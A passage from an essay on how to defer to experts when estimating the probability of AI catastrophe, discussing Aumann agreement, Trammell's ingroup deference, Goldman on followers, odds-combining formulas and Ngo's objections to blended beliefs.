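A person who has decided to defer still has to choose which group to defer to. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who wanted to know whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful were possible. Experts on explosives would mostly have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. The physicists were the right experts, but an outsider had to understand that the question was about atomic nuclei to know that.

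It is also hard to decide which group to defer to on P(doom). Machine-learning researchers understand the systems, superforecasters are better at forecasting, and people who study existential risk have spent the longest on the question but are a self-selected group. Lewis suggests looking for people in one group who move towards another group's view after talking to its members, such as explosives experts who came to agree with the physicists. The organised debates about AI risk produced little movement of this kind.

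He also considers a compromise in which people decide for themselves which considerations matter and defer to experts on how much weight each deserves. For P(doom), this could mean choosing one's own list of steps to catastrophe and asking the best-informed people about each step. An AI engineer could estimate how soon a system will have a given ability, and someone who studies governments could estimate how likely they are to react in time.

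Where the experts remain split, Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer. There is also more than one way to split the difference. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration gave 20% and 0.12%. Their average is about 10%, but converting them to odds and taking the geometric mean, which is the midpoint on a scale of ratios, gives 1.7%. Someone who wants to treat both groups equally has to choose between these answers, and can't make that choice by deferring to the groups.

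### Why a disagreement should be surprising

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that certain ideal reasoners can't agree to disagree. They start with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they would give before seeing any evidence, and update it correctly by Bayes' rule. Both facts are common knowledge, meaning that each reasoner knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. If the probabilities they now give to an event are also common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

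Two forecasters can come to agree without sharing their evidence. If one puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other at 25%, each learns that the other has seen something relevant and revises her estimate. They announce the new figures, learn a little more from those, and continue until the figures match.

Real people go on disagreeing, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must fail. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Ingroup Deference*, points out that this undermines a common way of dismissing sceptics. Yudkowsky thinks AI will probably cause a catastrophe and Mark Zuckerberg doesn't, and people say that Zuckerberg hasn't studied the arguments. But Zuckerberg knows that Yudkowsky has studied them for decades, and he still isn't convinced. Under Aumann's conditions, hearing Yudkowsky's opinion would have been enough to change Zuckerberg's mind. Zuckerberg's continued disagreement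 is therefore some evidence against Yudkowsky's view, just as Yudkowsky's opinion is evidence for it. Trammell draws a comparison with Sikh scholars, who know the arguments about Sikhism better than anyone, though few outsiders would accept their conclusions for that reason.

When two people disagree only because they started from different priors, nobody has a good method for deciding whose prior was better. Trammell proposes using what one knows about how a group came to its view. A person who has followed a community for years may know much more about this than an outsider. If the community's unusual view came from learning to a greater extent than outsiders would expect, she should move towards it. If its members held the view from the start, she should move away from them, towards everyone else.

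A simplified version of his example shows how much this knowledge can matter. Half of a population starts out giving an event a 33% chance, and the other half gives it 50%. Anna does some research, which has a 10% chance of justifying a rise of 17 percentage points, a 10% chance of justifying an equal fall, and otherwise reveals nothing. Afterwards she says 50%. She is eight times as likely to have started at 50% and found nothing as to have started at 33% and found evidence for a rise. Someone who doesn't know where she started should therefore raise his own estimate by only about 2 points. A friend who knows that she started at 33% should raise his by the full 17, and one who knows that she started at 50% shouldn't change his at all.

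Trammell applied the rule to several beliefs that are unusually common among effective altruists. He would give their views on explosive economic growth from AI significantly more weight than other people's, because many of them seemed to start with ordinary expectations and change their minds through research. He would give their views on polyamory less weight than other people's, since they had put no more thought into it than anyone else and the community attracts people who are open to new things. He would give their views on existential risk from AI only slightly more weight than other people's. Many were worried before anybody had done much research, and people who found the worry absurd tended to leave, but he thought learning explained a little more of the concern than a sceptical outsider would guess.

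Newer evidence bears on both parts of the rule. Dwarkesh Patel publicly defended long timelines before changing his mind, which looks like learning, though about timelines rather than P(doom). By contrast, the audience at the Harvard talk put the risk at 51% before Nate Soares spoke, and the tournament participants who worried most about AI tended to worry about other dangers too. Public news, such as AI's progress in mathematics, gives insiders no special reason to trust each other, because sceptics have seen it too.

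Suppose an outsider who puts the risk at 2% meets a community that puts it at 25%. If its members also started at 2%, what they learned multiplied their odds by about 16, and she can raise her own estimate to 25%. If they started at 15%, what they learned multiplied their odds by only 1.9, which would take her to 3.7%. If she had already gone up to 10% because she assumed they had learned a great deal, finding out that they started at 15% should bring her most of the way back down.

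These starting points are hard to determine. One reader asked whether Toby Ord was already concerned about existential risks in 2009 because he had an unusual outlook or because he had noticed things that others had missed. The reader also thought that most people find a community better informed than they expected once they get to know it, so effective altruists who applied the rule would defer too much to each other because they know other communities less well. Trammell agreed, but saw these as difficulties in applying the rule, not faults in it. In AI safety, the difficulties seem serious enough that two honest people could apply the rule and move their estimates in opposite directions.

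### Followers who would agree anyway

Someone who defers to a community also has to decide how much its size matters. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in *Experts* (2001) that followers add no evidence if they would agree with their leader whether or not the leader is right.

Suppose a leader says that the risk is above 10%, and a follower then agrees. The follower's agreement changes the odds that the claim is true by the factor

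$$\frac{P(\text{follower agrees} \mid \text{leader says so, claim true})}{P(\text{follower agrees} \mid \text{leader says so, claim false})}.$$

A follower who accepts everything the leader says would agree whether the leader was right or wrong, so even a thousand such followers leave the odds where the leader's claim put them. If a follower thinks for herself and would agree 90% of the time when the leader is right but only 60% when the leader is wrong, her agreement multiplies the odds that the leader is right by 1.5. Ten people who each checked the claim separately in this way and agreed would multiply the odds by about 58. If their checks let through 85% of false claims instead of 60%, the ten would multiply the odds by only 1.8.

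A follower's dissent can be more informative than her agreement. If she agrees with 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, her rejection of a claim lowers the odds that it is true by a factor of four. Her agreement would raise them by only 50%.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued that an opinion can add something even when it depends on someone else's, because followers usually choose whom to follow and many keep watching for signs that their source has become unreliable. A person who adopts a doctor's diagnosis after checking the doctor's record has used her own judgment, even though she knows no medicine.

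Goldman's factor can give weight to followers who would have left an unreliable leader, because they are more likely to still be following when the leader is right. But their support has a limit. Suppose good judges are right 80% of the time about questions like this one, poor judges are right half the time, and the claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. A listener who thinks the leader is equally likely to be either kind of judge should give the claim a 65% chance once the leader has endorsed it. If many careful followers have checked the leader's record, the listener may become sure that the leader is a good judge, which raises her estimate to 80%. More followers of this kind can't raise it further, because none of them has examined the claim.

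People who follow Yudkowsky because he saw the importance of AI early, or because his essays impressed them, are mostly vouching for him. Their support is weaker evidence if they relied on the same reputation when they chose him. TsviBT warned that deference reinforces itself when people choose whom to follow based on how many others already do.

### Combining two probabilities

When two people have separate evidence, averaging their probabilities can waste some of it. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran and three colleagues, describes an alternative that in its simplest form multiplies the two people's odds. If two doctors independently become 80% sure that a treatment is safe, each has odds of 4 to 1, which multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. Easwaran and colleagues use the word "synergy" for the way two people can both end up more confident than either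 was alone. With this method, the order in which people hear each other's opinions doesn't matter, whereas repeated averaging gives some people's opinions more weight than others'.

This simple form treats 50% as the starting point, which is why it made Nadia less worried when she heard a colleague say 25%. For P(doom) it is better to divide by the odds that both people would give on the information they share:

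$$\text{combined odds} = \frac{\text{first person's odds} \times \text{second person's odds}}{\text{odds on the shared information}}.$$

The next table applies this to two researchers who put the risk at 10% and 25%.

| Risk on the shared information alone | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 79% |
| 5% | 41% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% |

In the first row, the researchers have read nothing in common that bears on the question, and each has found her own reasons for worry, so together they have much more reason to worry than either had alone. In the third row, their common reading already justifies 10%, so only the second researcher has anything to add. In the fourth row, the common reading justifies 25%, and the first researcher must privately know something reassuring. Most people in AI safety have read many of the same arguments, so the lower rows often apply. But hardly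 anyone can say what probability those arguments alone would justify.

Separate evidence isn't always independent in the sense the formula requires. Lewis borrows an example from Hal Finney in which two people want to know whether two coins both landed heads. Each looks at a different coin, sees heads, and says 50%. When they hear each other's answer, they can work out that the probability is 100%, because anyone who had seen tails would have said 0%. The formula gives only 75%, starting from the 25% that both would have said before looking.

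Something similar can happen with P(doom). Suppose a catastrophe requires AI to be both very capable and badly misaligned. One person may have discovered that it will be capable and another that it will be misaligned, but each reports a moderate probability because they are unsure about the other condition. Together they have grounds for a much higher probability, but they would have to tell each other their reasons to find it, because averaging or multiplying their odds would not reveal it.

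### Blended beliefs and decisions

Ngo doubts that people should base decisions on blended probabilities. In a comment under *Ingroup Deference*, he imagined someone with a new plan. She thinks it has a 90% chance of working and would then earn $1,000. Experts think it has a 10% chance of working and would then earn only $100. If she trusts herself and the experts equally and averages each number separately, she gets a 50% chance of earning $550, so the plan is worth $275. But if she first calculates the plan's worth on each view, she gets $900 on her own and $10 on the experts', which average to $455.

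The second answer is right. The first is wrong because the chance of success and the size of the prize both depend on whether she or the experts understand the situation better. Ngo concluded that all-things-considered probabilities are a bad guide to action, and said he now states them only with that warning.

Trammell replied with the example of someone who sees the corner of an object sticking out of the ground, which may be a box of treasure or a huge boulder. The box would be both easier to dig up and more valuable. Nobody thinks this is a problem for probability, because one multiplies the chance that it is treasure by the chance of digging it up if it is treasure, and then by the treasure's value. The same method works for Ngo's plan:

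$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times \$1{,}000 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times \$100 = \$455.$$

Every number in this calculation is an ordinary probability or value, and the 0.5 is an all-things-considered judgment about whom to trust. Trammell is right that deference doesn't cause the error.

Ngo had already given part of an answer in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). He accepts that people could combine only the final values, but says they mostly don't. Lewis recommends modesty about nearly every belief, and Garfinkel discussed using deference to estimate risks, so in practice people blend probabilities one at a time.

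Averaging advisers' P(doom) figures separately from their estimates of a project's effect can make the project look better than any of them believes it is. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 90% and thinks a safety project would remove 1% of it, or 0.9 percentage points. An optimist puts the risk at 10% and thinks the project would remove 20% of it, or 2 points. A funder who trusts them equally should expect a reduction of 1.45 points. But if she averages the two risks to get 50% and the two effects to get 10.5%, then multiplies them, she will expect more than 5 points. A funder who wants to defer should therefore ask each adviser how many percentage points of risk the project would remove, because she can't work that out from their P(doom) figures alone.

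Some of Ngo's other objections are harder to meet. People with different worldviews may value different things, leaving no common unit for comparing their estimates. The payoff expected under one worldview may also be so large that it decides every calculation, however little the decision-maker trusts that worldview. Ngo would rather work out which policies follow from each worldview and then look for a compromise, such as the budget shares he discussed with Rohin Shah. But he admits that it is harder to learn whose advice is good than whose predictions are accurate, since people rarely see what would have happened under other advice.

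### Whether anyone knows enough to defer to

All these methods assume that somebody's estimate of P(doom) contains knowledge. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected that assumption in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argued that a forecaster can get a probability from the frequency of similar past events or from a well-tested theory, and that neither exists for extinction by AI. That leaves personal judgment, and nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at judging an event that has never happened. They concluded that governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers, which doesn't mean that the risk is zero.

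The 2022 tournament partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since accuracy on its short-term questions gave no reason to prefer either camp's P(doom). Their argument is strongest when applied to governments, as they intended. Governments owe people reasons they can examine, whereas someone choosing a career can act on a hunch without justifying it to anyone.

A decision can depend on the probability of catastrophe even when nobody knows it. Suppose a safety law would be worth its cost if the risk were above 1%. A government that rejects the law because the estimates are unreliable is acting as if the risk were lower than that, with no better grounds than forecasters have for 10%. Critics can fairly object that the same reasoning would justify expensive precautions against any imaginable disaster. AI differs from an imaginary disaster because experts understand parts of the problem, such as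 how fast the systems are improving and how they behave in tests, and outsiders can reasonably defer to them on those parts.

Deferring to experts on individual premises would only partly narrow the range of estimates. If experts confirmed Carlsmith's figures for his first three premises, the combined probability of those three would be 21%. The other three concern what would happen once people deployed such systems. If reasonable people put the combined chance of those three anywhere between 1% and 80%, the final estimate could still be anything from 0.2% to 17%. A government considering the safety law would know much more about AI, but would still have to decide without knowing whether the risk was above 1%.
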